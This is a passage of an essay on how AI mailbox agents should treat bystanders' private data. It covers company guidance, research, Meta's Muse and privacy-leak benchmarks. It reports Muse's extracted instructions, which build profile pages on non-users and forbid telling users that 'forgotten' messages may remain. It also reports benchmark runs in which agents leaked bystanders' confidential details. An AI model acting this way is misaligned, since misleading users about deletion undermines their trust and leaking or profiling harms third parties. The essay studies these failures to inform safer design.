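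The agent also probably can't know what to add up. Guo and colleagues found that people differ in what they find acceptable for an agent to disclose. Daniel may tell anyone who asks about his medication, or he may have told only Maya. The agent could ask him, but that would be a strange message to get about a lunch, and it would reveal that software had been reading his mail. When the agent doesn't know, taking the easy precaution is better than averaging everybody's guesses.

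It seems sensible for a mailbox agent to follow a few constraints on conduct, with an exception for emergencies, and to give bystanders modest weight when it chooses between ways of doing what the user wants. The agent still works for Maya, but it picks the option that is gentler on bystanders when that makes little difference to her.

### Anthropic's rules for Claude

Under Claude's constitution, Claude should give weight to third parties' interests but not represent them in a negotiation. This rules out a *w* of 1, because an agent that weighted both sides' interests equally would be representing both.

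That leaves a mixture of the second and third rules. When a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Anthropic wants Claude to do what is "most beneficial", which suggests adding up benefits and harms. In the same sentence it compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others, which is a side constraint. The more detailed guidance is mostly about weighing. Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. It should avoid acts whose risks to people "inside or outside of the conversation" clearly outweigh the benefits, so the user gets the benefit of the doubt in close cases.

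Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked, and treats harm Claude causes directly as worse than harm that someone else freely commits with its help. If Maya asks only for a table and the agent mentions the medication unprompted, both principles count against the agent. If she dictates the sentence herself, more of the responsibility is hers, though Claude may still decline.

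Anthropic's guidance covers Daniel less directly than it covers someone taking part in the conversation. The passage on non-principals is about caring for "humans in a conversation", such as someone whose words Claude is translating, but Daniel's message reaches Claude only as an input. The general guidance on avoiding harm protects him, as does "individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance", one of fourteen values that Anthropic lists in no particular order. A more specific default forbids Claude to help with illegal privacy violations regardless of the operator's instructions, but its wording covers violations against users, and Daniel is not a user.

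Anthropic prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. But it acknowledges that clear rules make most sense when errors are severe, when judgment may not be robust, or when people have an incentive to manipulate the model. The second condition seems to apply fairly often to bystander privacy. Developers learn from users' complaints about bad answers, but usually nobody tells them when an agent misjudges what a bystander would mind.

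### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a comparable document called the Model Spec. The company announced the newest version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganising its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Those affected can include people outside the conversation, such as Daniel. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the approach.

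The new version also has a section on memories, earlier conversations and material from tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) calls it the most interesting part for teams that build agents on OpenAI's models. Such material should help the model understand what people intend and prefer. Daniel's message could do that in two ways. It helps the agent choose a restaurant for Maya, and its wording is evidence of what he would want done with the message.

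Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. The detailed rules in the October 2025 edition are therefore probably still a fair guide, although a deployer should check them against the current wording. In that edition, OpenAI (2025) put privacy at the "root" level, where no developer or user can override it. The model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. For example, it may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. This side constraint mainly addresses a user who asks the model to look somebody up.

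The rule on side effects fits Maya's case better. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company added it in September 2025, as its models moved from chat to acting in the world. The model should minimize side effects, prefer reversible steps, and disrupt "the user, as well as non-users" as little as possible. Sending an email is one of OpenAI's examples of a side effect, and nobody can reliably take an email back, so the rule supports redacting the thread before it goes out. Other parts of the rule focus on the user. The bad surprises it covers are outcomes the user might not have intended, and its warning about what the model sends to other tools mentions "sensitive user data".

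An exception that matters a great deal to bystanders whose data is in a user's files allows the model to translate, summarise or reformat sensitive content that the user has directly provided. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should produce it, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. OpenAI reasons that reformatting adds little risk because the user already has the data, and that the model should assume the user had the right to provide it.

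That reasoning works for one file in a chat, but what "directly provided" means is less clear when an agent searches a mailbox. If the search results don't count, a strict reading of the privacy rule would stop the agent from reminding Maya of something Daniel told her, which is absurd. If they do count, the rule protects no one in her mail whenever she asks for a summary. The assumption that reformatting adds little risk also fails at scale, because a list of every illness mentioned in ten years of mail is far easier to misuse than the mail itself. OpenAI does limit the exception to information, so the rule on side effects would still apply to sending the list to someone.

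Both companies' documents count the interests of a person who is only mentioned, but give that person no say in what the model does. OpenAI's privacy rule is firmer when a user asks the model to find a stranger's phone number. But Anthropic's guidance probably protects people better when their data is already in the user's files, because Claude has to consider how likely and how bad the harm is, whereas OpenAI tells its model to assume that the user had permission.

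### Criticisms and replies

An obvious objection is that companies with interests of their own are deciding how much other people's interests count. Anthropic includes legal and reputational harm to itself among the harms Claude should avoid. In 2025, OpenAI named protecting itself from such harm as one of the Model Spec's goals. Both companies therefore have a reason to prevent scandals, but that incentive is weakest for people like Daniel, who can't cause a scandal over something they never find out about.

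The companies can reasonably reply that they publish these documents, which lets outsiders object to particular sentences. Anthropic also tells Claude not to favour the company's interests when deciding how to help people, and OpenAI made some changes in 2025 in response to public input gathered through its Collective Alignment process. Public consultation could help bystanders more than most groups, since nearly everyone is a bystander. But a company would have to ask people to answer as bystanders, because someone answering a question about ChatGPT will naturally think of herself as its user.

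Both documents are also vague. Neither gives a figure for *w*, and "clearly outweighs" could mean almost anything. A precise figure would help little, because the result depends just as much on how the model estimates harm. Worked examples would be more useful if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Model Spec is that in many of its new examples, several reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Maya's thread is a difficult case because she means no harm, sending it may be legal, and the careful option has a downside for her.

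Even a perfect document would not guarantee good conduct. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic also says Claude may fall short of the constitution. A deployer should treat both documents as statements of intent and test what the agent sends to the caterer.

### Research on serving several people

The technical work starts from assistance games, a model that Stuart Russell and his colleagues developed. In an assistance game, a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it has to infer from what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and Russell, 2020) extends this to several people. The machine maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, which is the second rule with equal weights. Results from voting theory carry over, so people may gain by misrepresenting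 what they want. In the version the paper analyses, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and sending a false signal lowers their own payoff from that choice, which reduces the incentive to lie.

Neither half of this works well for an agent handling a mailbox. The only thing Daniel does that the agent could learn from is a message he wrote for another purpose. People who know about the agent can exaggerate without penalty. A landlord could write that any discount would ruin him, and an agent that gave weight to reported suffering would bargain less hard for Maya. A constraint against passing on confidences gives the landlord much less to exploit, because its strength doesn't depend on how badly he says he would suffer.

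*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) takes a broader view. It treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society, and considers an assistant misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. An assistant is therefore misaligned if it helps its user dominate other people, or if it restricts its user too much for the sake of a collective goal. This describes the two ways to get *w* wrong well, but it is less helpful in the case of the six curious guests, where "society" gains at the expense of one member.

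Later work has moved away from adding up preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that a system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that an AI system's conduct must be justifiable to everyone it affects, so following its user's intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, isn't enough. They favor fair processes for choosing the principles it follows. On this account, Daniel is owed a justification even though he has no relationship with the provider. The lack of such a relationship was a problem for the information fiduciary argument.

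Negotiating over every email would be impractical. *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement the affected people would reach, using simple rules of thumb for ordinary cases and more careful reasoning when the stakes justify it. For the caterer, a rule such as "leave out what the recipient doesn't need" is enough, and Maya and Daniel would plausibly both accept it. The paramedic's question deserves more thought. The weakness of this approach is that the agent has to imagine what Daniel would agree to, and it may conveniently assume he is more easy-going than he is.

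Research from 2026 suggests that developers won't fix this by listening to users. In the pilot by Staab and colleagues, most of the privacy failures happened on steps where the agent had done what the user asked, so training an agent on user satisfaction will reward many of those steps. Someone also has to grade the agent's emails from the bystander's side. A developer could show some of its raters the finished email and Daniel's original message, and ask how they would feel if they had written that message.

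## Reading and keeping: how much an agent should look at and remember

Much of what can go wrong for Daniel starts before the agent writes to anyone, when it opens his message and keeps something from it. Reading less and storing less trade off against each other. An agent that remembers nothing has to go through Maya's mail again for every lunch, but one that has noted "no alcohol for Daniel" can leave his message closed next time. It therefore makes more sense to treat the two as a single duty of restraint than to limit each separately. Data protection lawyers call this data minimisation, which means collecting, using and keeping no more personal data than the task needs. For a mailbox agent, it involves four choices.

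### What to open, read, store and reuse

Each account Maya connects to the agent saves her some work, because the agent can check her calendar against her mail and her chats. It also lets the agent combine things that Daniel kept apart, such as what he wrote from his work address and what he told her in a private chat. Users of Muse, a personal agent that Meta (2026) launched in September, can let it read their mail without letting it send any. This keeps the agent from sending an email that embarrasses Maya, but Daniel may object to the agent reading his messages, and permission to read a mailbox covers messages from everyone who ever wrote to it.

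The agent can then search narrowly for each task or read in bulk. Bulk reading finds more. A search for "lunch" or "vegetarian" would miss Daniel's message, which is about after-work drinks, and might also miss a nut allergy mentioned in a thread about a birthday cake. But bulk reading also opens every note like Priya's about Tom's marriage, which a narrow search would leave unopened. And if an agent reads on a schedule instead of for a task, nobody can say how much of the reading was necessary, because there is no task to judge it against.

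If the agent stores what it found, Maya doesn't have to repeat herself, and the agent can make suggestions she didn't ask for. For Daniel, a stored note is in some ways riskier than the message it came from. It is shorter and easier to find, it has lost his tone, and it can remain after the facts have changed. His medication was new when he wrote, and he may have finished it long ago. A note may also surface in an unrelated task, as happened with Gemini in the *FORGETMENOT* tests.

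Finally, the provider may want to reuse what the agent reads, for instance to train its models. Maya gains least from this use, since the product improves by about the same amount whether or not her mailbox contributes. It is also the riskiest use for bystanders, because the provider can delete a note but can't easily remove one message's influence from a trained model. The provider therefore needs a much better reason to reuse Daniel's message than to let the agent read it.

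### What Muse records about other people

Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, is an example of these choices in a popular product. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. Time's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) put the number of users at 4 million about a month after the launch. Meta gives an example similar to Maya's lunch, in which Muse can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations.

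In October, journalists reported on Muse's internal instructions. According to Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), WIRED got them from Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher who had extracted them. The instructions tell Muse to keep "a page for every person in the user's life" and to update the pages every hour. The pages, which aren't public, cover family, partners, friends, colleagues and people the user only follows. Time, which reviewed the instructions itself, found that the pages include people who don't use Muse.

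A page may start almost empty and fill up over time. Tech Times lists its categories as Facts, History, The relationship, In common, Open Threads and Strengthening. Facts can include where someone lives and what they do. Muse also logs birthdays and anniversaries, past trips, resolved conflicts, and ongoing matters such as a move to a new flat. Other entries are closer to judgments, such as how close two people are, how they treat each other and what their relationship seems to need. Time also reports entries on disputes and "tensions and alliances" within the user's social group.

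If Muse followed these instructions in Maya's mailbox, it might record on Daniel's page, under Facts, that he avoids alcohol because of medication, and under History, that he turned down drinks. Under Open Threads, it might remind Maya that she never asked how the treatment went, and under Strengthening, which is for ways to improve a relationship, it might suggest that she ask him now. Each entry follows naturally from the one before, but together they turn a polite excuse into a conversation topic, and Daniel may have kept the excuse short to avoid that conversation.

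Tom could have a page too. Time says the pages cover people the user has mentioned, so a single reply from Maya to Priya ("poor Tom!") might be enough for him to get one.

Meta tells Muse to rely only on the evidence it has and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank page. This good rule protects bystanders from the crudest errors, but it doesn't help when the evidence is gossip. Priya's note is good evidence that she thinks Tom's marriage is ending. A page that records the divorce as a fact about Tom goes beyond that evidence.

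These reports rest mainly on instructions, which show what Meta wants the agent to do but not how much the average page contains. Still, a Meta spokesperson did not dispute Time's findings, and the company seems to be investing further in memory. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced a newer model for agents on 12 October and promoted a feature called "Active Memory".

### Lessons that leave the mailbox

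Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud that also stores the user's data. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) calls this machine the "system of record" and says that only limited data leaves it, for running the model and for telemetry (technical reports on how the software is working).

According to the instructions that Time reviewed, Muse agents on many machines also "teach each other through shared lessons". An agent has to remove the user's name and other identifying information before sharing a lesson, which might be about when Muse's nudges are most persuasive. Meta told Time that it uses these de-identified lessons to improve the product as a whole and doesn't pass them directly from one user's machine to another's.

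A lesson about the best time of day for a reminder puts no bystander at risk, but one drawn from an unusual event might, because a story can identify someone without a name. If an agent reported how it had handled a guest who gave up alcohol after a rare diagnosis, the guest's friends might recognise him. An agent that removes identifying details itself also has to notice that details like these point to a person. Hussain and colleagues found that older models were poor at working out who the other people in a piece of data were.

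Bystanders may have a second complaint, about how their data is used, which de-identification doesn't resolve. Suppose agents learned from thousands of mailboxes which wording gets reluctant friends to accept an invitation. The lesson would identify nobody, but agents would be using what those friends wrote to persuade people like them. It is unknown whether Muse learns anything of this kind. A provider could prevent it by letting the agent learn only how to use its tools, such as how to read a restaurant's booking page.

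### What control a non-user has

Meta answers its critics by pointing to the control users have. They choose which apps Muse connects to and can disconnect them at any time, opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, and tell Muse to "forget" specific things. Meta also says that Muse doesn't share users' conversations or stored data with its advertising systems, and it told Time that the data doesn't go to other Muse agents. The company describes what Muse remembers as "including information about others that you choose to share".

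Maya controls all the settings on this list. The promises about advertising and other agents protect Daniel, but he can't check them or switch anything off. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė (2026) writes that "there's no way to opt out", whether you use Muse or not. The phrase "you choose to share" also fits a mailbox poorly. Maya chose to connect her mail, but she didn't pick out Daniel's message and may not remember that it exists.

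If Daniel hears about the agent, he can ask Maya to have it forget him. But Time reports that forgetting something doesn't necessarily erase the message in which the user shared it, and that Muse's instructions forbid the agent to tell the user that the original may remain visible in the chat. Maya might therefore assure Daniel in good faith that everything is gone. As with erasure under the GDPR, his email would also still be in her mailbox, where the agent could find it during a later update. A provider that offers a "forget" command should at least tell the user what the command doesn't delete.

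An opt-out for non-users is hard to build because a provider can only leave Daniel out if it can recognise him. It could keep a list of addresses whose owners don't want a page, much as some countries keep lists of phone numbers that salespeople may not call. Each agent would check a message's sender against the list before storing anything about them. The provider would have to scramble the addresses and use them for nothing else. The list would work for Daniel, who writes from a known address, but not for Tom, who appears only as a first name in someone else's note.

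Companies have built files on people who never joined their services. When users give an app their phone's address book, its developer can use the contacts to build these "shadow profiles", a practice that Scientific American traces to accusations against Facebook in 2011. If thirty of Daniel's friends and colleagues used Muse, by contrast, each of their machines could hold a partial page about him, but there would be no single file. Anyone who could read all thirty pages would know far more about him than any of his friends does. Keeping the machines separate therefore protects him even more than it protects Maya.

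It is uncertain how well those walls will hold. *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta engineers found a flaw that would have let Muse users break into the database beneath the service, and that the company rushed to fix it just before the launch. One unnamed insider told the news site 404 Media that many senior engineers think a massive data breach is inevitable, but this is only a prediction, and it isn't clear whether the database held the pages on friends and family. Sheasha says Meta designed the system on the assumption that someone may be attacking the agent, and the company offers up to $300,000 to outsiders who report flaws. Both accounts could be true, since a well-defended store of other people's secrets can still be worth attacking, and the surest way to limit what a breach exposes is to store less.

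Most of the problems here don't depend on Meta's motives, though EPIC notes that many people suspect Muse of being another way for Meta to gather personal data. If a non-profit with an excellent reputation ran the same hourly updates, Daniel would know just as little about them.

### What the Irish regulator settled about training

The Irish Data Protection Commission leads the EU's supervision of many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. On 4 December 2026 it reported that several companies had planned to train AI models on data extracted from private messages through agents and similar tools. The companies committed not to do so after what the Commission calls extensive engagement.

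The Commission gave a reason that goes beyond the interests of users. It called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and said that it doesn't comply with the GDPR. This is a better result for Daniel than an opt-out. An opt-out works only for people who know about the training and have an account with a settings page, so the only safe default for everyone else is that the training doesn't happen. (The Commission also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, which remains useful for other kinds of data.)

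The outcome is less complete for health and other special category data. Companies may not train on such data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have promised not to use it, and discussions continue.

The Commission named no companies, so outsiders can't check a particular product against the commitments. It announced a set of promises rather than a formal decision, though it has reserved the right to take further action. It also limited the statement to training, and said that it and other European authorities would keep assessing other issues with agents. An agent can therefore still read Daniel's message, summarise it, draw conclusions from it and remember it without breaking any of the promises.

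The first dispute will probably be about summaries. If an agent writes a page about Daniel from his emails, a company might argue that the page is the agent's own text, not a private communication, and train on it. The Commission's reasoning suggests that this argument should fail. Training on private messages intrudes on Daniel because of what they reveal about him, and a good summary reveals the same things. Training on a conclusion the agent drew from his messages also intrudes on him, and the conclusion may reveal something he never wrote down. A cautious provider would treat anything derived from private messages the same way as the messages themselves.

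### When a helpful note becomes a profile

An agent should still remember some things about other people. If Ines, Maya's imagined human assistant, forgot a guest's nut allergy between lunches, Maya would rightly be annoyed, and the guest might end up in hospital. Restaurants and hotels keep such notes, and most guests are pleased. An allergy is health data, so a ban on storing anything sensitive would forbid the note that bystanders most want an agent to keep.

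The allergy note is welcome because the guest told people about it so that they would remember it, and the note is used for exactly that. A profile collects what the agent can find about someone in case it comes in handy. Between the two lie many notes that are hard to classify, and five tests can help:

- **Source.** Did the person tell the user this, and for what purpose? News from a third party, like Priya's about Tom, has a weaker claim to a place in memory.
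- **Sensitivity.** How much would it hurt the person if the wrong reader saw the note?
- **Inference.** Did the person say it, or did the agent work it out?
- **Duration.** How long will the note be both true and useful?
- **Reuse.** Will the agent use it only for the kind of occasion it was meant for?

Agents should be especially careful about what they infer. Time found that Muse's designers want the agent to work out even goals that users "have not said out loud". Carissa Véliz, quoted in Tech Times, points out that both correct and incorrect inferences are worrying. A correct one can reveal what someone chose to keep quiet, and an incorrect one can stick to a person who has no chance to deny it.

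Incorrect guesses about people may be common. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Peng and colleagues on "digital twins", AI models meant to answer as a particular person would. Each twin drew on more than 500 answers the person had given about themselves. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' answers still correlated at only 0.20 with the person's real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Maya's agent would have much less to go on when it guesses at Daniel's state of mind from a few emails.

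The agent could write at least three different notes after reading Daniel's message.

| Test | "Offer Daniel soft drinks" | "Daniel is on new medication" | "Daniel may be seriously ill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Daniel, explaining what he drinks | Daniel, giving Maya a reason | Nobody |
| Sensitivity | Low, since colleagues can see what he orders | High | High, and harmful if false |
| Inference | Hardly any | None | Entirely inferred |
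| Duration | Until he orders a glass of wine | Unknown, and "new" is soon out of date | No sensible period |
| Reuse | The next meal Maya plans | Nothing she needs it for | Might affect whom she picks for a project |
| Decision | Keep, and check it before relying on it | Leave it in the message | Don't write it |

The tests don't produce a score, and a note can fail one and still be worth keeping. The note about the nut allergy, for example, is sensitive but does well on the other tests. A note that the agent inferred and could use for an unrelated decision is bad even if the subject seems trivial, because someone can lose an opportunity without knowing why.

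Notes that pass the tests individually can still reveal too much together. Someone who read twenty harmless notes filed under Daniel's name could learn when he is away, who his friends are and when he is short of money, so the way an agent organises its memory matters too. An agent that files notes by task ("team lunches: one nut allergy, one guest who doesn't drink") has little reason to gather more about anyone, while one that keeps a page for each person and returns every hour to fill the gaps has a reason to collect whatever is missing. By this standard, Muse's pages are profiles from the start, even though many of their entries would pass as notes.

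Critics could reasonably object that people have always remembered details about their friends, and that some users badly need those details written down. For someone with memory loss, a page explaining who a friend is, how they met and what they last talked about could make it possible to keep the friendship. This is a good argument for letting a user ask for a page on a particular person, but a much weaker one for creating pages on everybody by default, including people the user has never met.

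### Design options and their costs

The agent can limit each search to the people, dates and subjects that the task requires. Suppose Maya's ten years of mail amount to 50,000 messages, of which the eight guests sent 900 in the past year. Searching only those 900 would cut the messages within reach by about 98%, and searching them for words related to food, drink and allergies would leave only a few to open. The agent will miss some things this way, such as an allergy that a guest mentioned two years ago. Maya can remove much of that risk by asking the guests what they can't eat or drink, which also gets her current answers. If the agent needs her permission for every wider search, she will probably start approving the requests without reading them, so it should ask only when a narrow search has failed.

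**Letting memory expire.** An agent can delete a note about a lunch date the day after the lunch, and might keep a drinks preference for a year. Forgetting an allergy is dangerous, so it is safer for the agent to keep that note and ask the guest to confirm it from time to time. The expiry period should run from the date of the original message. If it restarts whenever an hourly update rewrites a page, nothing on the page ever expires. Copies in logs and backups have to expire as well.

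A designer can prevent an agent from storing inferences about bystanders by requiring every note about them to link to a passage in which somebody said it, and by having a second model reject notes that go beyond the passage. The agent would still draw inferences while working on a task but would not keep them afterwards. Maya would lose some of the more impressive suggestions, such as a hint that Daniel seems unhappy lately, and some users would miss these. Paraphrase is also hard to tell apart from inference, so the second model will sometimes reject a useful note. But the agent would lose little of its usefulness for ordinary errands, because a task like booking a table rarely depends on inferences about anyone's feelings.

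**Encrypting against the provider.** Meta has promised a version of Muse for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine and gives only the user the key, so that even Meta can't read it. As of early October it wasn't available. Encryption would protect Daniel from curious staff, reuse of his messages and many kinds of breach, but not from Maya, whose agent could keep as full a page on him as before. Meta also couldn't tell Daniel what the pages say about him or correct a mistake, and could truthfully answer any request from him by saying that it doesn't know. Encryption is therefore worth adding to limits on what an agent remembers, but it is a poor replacement for them.

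**Keeping private messages out of the model.** A developer who wants an agent to know its user well can train a model on the user's messages, or leave the messages where they are and let the agent look things up. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, which used a decade of one volunteer's private messages. Training captured the volunteer's everyday chat style better, but looking things up worked better for opinions and preferences. An agent that runs errands needs to know preferences more than style, so the developer loses little by not training on the messages. Maya can also really delete a message if the agent only looks it up.

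A person's message history includes other people's words, and the problem this creates is most obvious in systems that imitate a person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that posed as one of its own developers in text chats, using ten years of that developer's personal messages. They asked 20 of the developer's friends and colleagues to tell the real person from an impostor. When the system competed with human friends to imitate the developer, the judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the developer, they picked the real person in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, but a system that does even this well has learned a lot from messages that other people helped to write. The researchers note that when commercial assistants began connecting to message archives, the strongest public objection to one of them was that conversation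 partners had never agreed to it.

Removing those partners' names would make an imitator somewhat less realistic. In the same study, people who tried to recognise a friend in a chat relied on writing style, personality and facts about the friend's life. Removing names should leave style mostly intact, but facts about a life involve other people, and "I went to Lisbon with [name removed]" won't fool anyone who was on the trip. Removing names also protects the partners only partly, as with Muse's shared lessons.

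An agent that plans lunches can do better by reading names but leaving them out of what it keeps. To book the same restaurant again, it only needs to remember "table for eight, one guest not drinking." It won't know which guest that is, but Daniel can tell the waiter.

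## Passing it on: what to tell whom

Daniel's remark about his medication can hurt him once it leaves Maya's mailbox and reaches the restaurant, the other guests or his manager. Any email, web form or calendar invitation the agent sends could carry it there, so the agent needs a check it can run on every outgoing message.

### A check before sending

1. Identify everyone who will be able to read the message.
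2. List the facts in it about people other than the user.
3. For each fact, ask whether the recipient needs it for the task, and whether passing it on fits the setting in which the person shared it.
4. Consider what the recipient could infer from the message and from what they already know.
5. Send the message, redact it, or ask the user.

A message often reaches more people than its address line shows. A reply may include the whole earlier thread, and everyone invited to a meeting can read its description. In the pilot by Staab and colleagues, an agent scheduling a meeting to dismiss an employee revealed to that employee that there had been a covert investigation. Agents also lose track of which channel they are writing in. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that promised to answer a confidential request "silently via email only" but posted this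 promise in a public chat, so everyone there learned that a secret existed.

Whether a recipient needs a fact is a separate question from whether it fits the setting. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of a medical appointment, for which the clinic may need the patient's medical history but not their finances. A fact can also be useful to the recipient and still not fit. If Tom works on Maya's team, knowing that his marriage is ending could help their manager plan, but Priya didn't write to Maya so that the manager would find out.

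An agent can also reveal something without stating it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, distinguishes inference, where a single response gives a fact away, from composition, where the fact emerges only from several responses together. Suppose the agent asks the restaurant on Monday to put alcohol-free drinks at one end of the table, and on Tuesday sends a seating plan with names. The agent never writes that Daniel doesn't drink, but a waiter with both messages can work it out. To catch this, the agent has to remember what it has told each recipient.

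Redacting also takes some care, because a restaurant that reads "One guest can't drink because of [removed]" learns that there is a reason worth hiding. Staab and colleagues designed their system to leave a fact out if possible, and otherwise to make it vaguer, mask it or, as a last resort, ask the user. If the vaguer or masked version would itself be a clue, the system should leave the fact out.

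### The restaurant booking

Suppose the agent's first draft reads: "Table for eight on Friday, please. Daniel can't drink because of new medication, and one guest has a severe nut allergy." The recipients are the restaurant's staff and the company that runs its booking system, plus the other guests if the agent copies them in.

| Fact in the draft | Does the restaurant need it? | Does it fit the setting it came from? | What the agent does |
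|---|---|---|---|
| One guest has a severe nut allergy | Yes, the kitchen has to plan for it | Yes, the guest told people so that they would act on it | Sends it without a name |
| One guest doesn't drink alcohol | Hardly, if the menu has good alternatives | Yes, anyone at the table can see it | Asks what alcohol-free drinks the restaurant serves |
| That guest is Daniel | No | Doubtful | Leaves it out |
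| Daniel is on new medication | No | No, he was explaining himself to Maya | Leaves it out |

Asking about the drinks list is slightly better than asking for drinks "for one guest who doesn't drink", because it reveals nothing about any guest. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists a request for non-alcoholic drinks among the cues that can suggest the writer is pregnant or Muslim. The restaurant can't connect such a guess to anyone in a party of eight strangers, but colleagues who see the email can. Huang and colleagues recommend the same approach for a traveller with diabetes, whose agent can ask whether a hotel room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication.

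The order of messages also matters. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that an agent may give a user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a table and move on to the next, leaving the address with the first. Maya's agent should first ask whether a restaurant has a table for eight, and mention the allergy only if it does.

The agent can't tell on its own whether Daniel has to avoid alcohol in food. If the set menu ends with a rum dessert, the agent should ask Maya to check with the guests, since a wrong guess could make Daniel ill.

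### How researchers began measuring disclosure

Two early tests set the pattern for measuring how well agents do this. PrivacyLens (2024), by Yijia Shao and colleagues, gives an agent material retrieved for a task and checks whether its final action discloses something private, for example by telling a manager about a job-search meeting. The test works the same way whether the job-seeker is the user or a colleague whose plans appear in the user's files. AgentDAM (2025), by Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues, gives an agent a document and a task on a website, then counts the facts the agent includes unnecessarily, such as a date of birth in a post that should be anonymous. It counts these facts whether they describe the user or a bystander.

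Both tests measure whether the agent states a secret outright. Using a newer test of the same kind of disclosure, Huang and colleagues found that the strongest recent models avoid it well when given clear instructions. Their 950 cases combine ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes such as diabetes or debt, and ten routine requests about travel, meals and scheduling. Each model drafted five replies per case, and a case counted as a leak if any of the five revealed the attribute. With an instruction not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash never named the attribute, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 named it in 0.9% of cases. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 named it in 14.7%, down from 55.2% without the instruction.

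Huang and colleagues then gave only the reply to another model and let it guess three times what the writer was hiding. After they subtracted correct guesses that did not depend on the sensitive records, the guesser's success rate was 25.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol and about 16% for both Gemini and Sonnet. Most of the clues were favours that nobody had asked for, such as a request for a low-salt meal. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason made little difference. Removing the name of the condition from the records also made little difference, because a model can still act on a list of medical supplies.

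The protected person in this test is always the user. The same thing could easily happen to Daniel, because an agent trying to be considerate to the guests has the same reason to volunteer details about them.

### AgentCIBench

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, June 2026) introduced AgentCIBench, a test for agents that operate a computer through its apps. Each of its 117 scenarios fills a messenger, a calendar, a to-do list and other apps with invented personal data and gives the agent an everyday request, such as sending a colleague the list of office supplies. Each scenario specifies which items the message must include and which it must leave out.

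Some scenarios put private items next to the relevant ones. Others use a vague request like "summarise my list", or a recipient who should see only part of the content. In contextual integrity terms, the scenarios vary the type of information, the transmission principle and the recipient. None varies whom the information is about, so the scores can't show whether agents guard Daniel's secrets less carefully than Maya's. Most of the protected data belongs to the user, and some is about bystanders.

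Twelve of the fifteen agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, leaking in 13.7% while including everything required in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required most often, in 96.6%, but also leaked most often, in 98.3%. A deployer who chose an agent for finishing its tasks could therefore get one of those that leak most often.

These rates are far higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios in which other models had completed the task and leaked information. They advise using the results only to rank agents. Newer models have also replaced several of the ones they tested.

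The main comparison gave agents the contents of the apps as text, without a screen to operate. The researchers then let the two Claude models with the lowest leak rates use the real interface on 50 scenarios. Many runs hit the 20-step limit before the agent had sent anything. Of the runs that produced a message or other output, Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of 14 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. With so few runs, the true rate for Opus could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. In one run, the user wanted to send someone named Nora the remaining items on a to-do list, and Opus sent all twelve items, including those about the vet and the plumber. In another, Sonnet put confidential personnel information about three of the user's staff into an update for a colleague. Those three people are bystanders, and the leak could harm them much more than the user would be harmed by Nora seeing the whole list.

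When Goel and Gurevych told three models to write down who the recipient was and what suited that recipient before composing the message, the average leak rate among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of messages containing everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. This step is essentially the start of the check above, and it takes only a few lines of text.

### PrivacyFlow

Staab and colleagues built a more elaborate version of such a check, called PrivacyFlow, and described it in October 2026. It works in phases:

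- **Triage.** The system rates how sensitive each item is. Its highest level is for sensitive data about people other than the user. It also looks for facts that would move between settings, such as family news in a public post.
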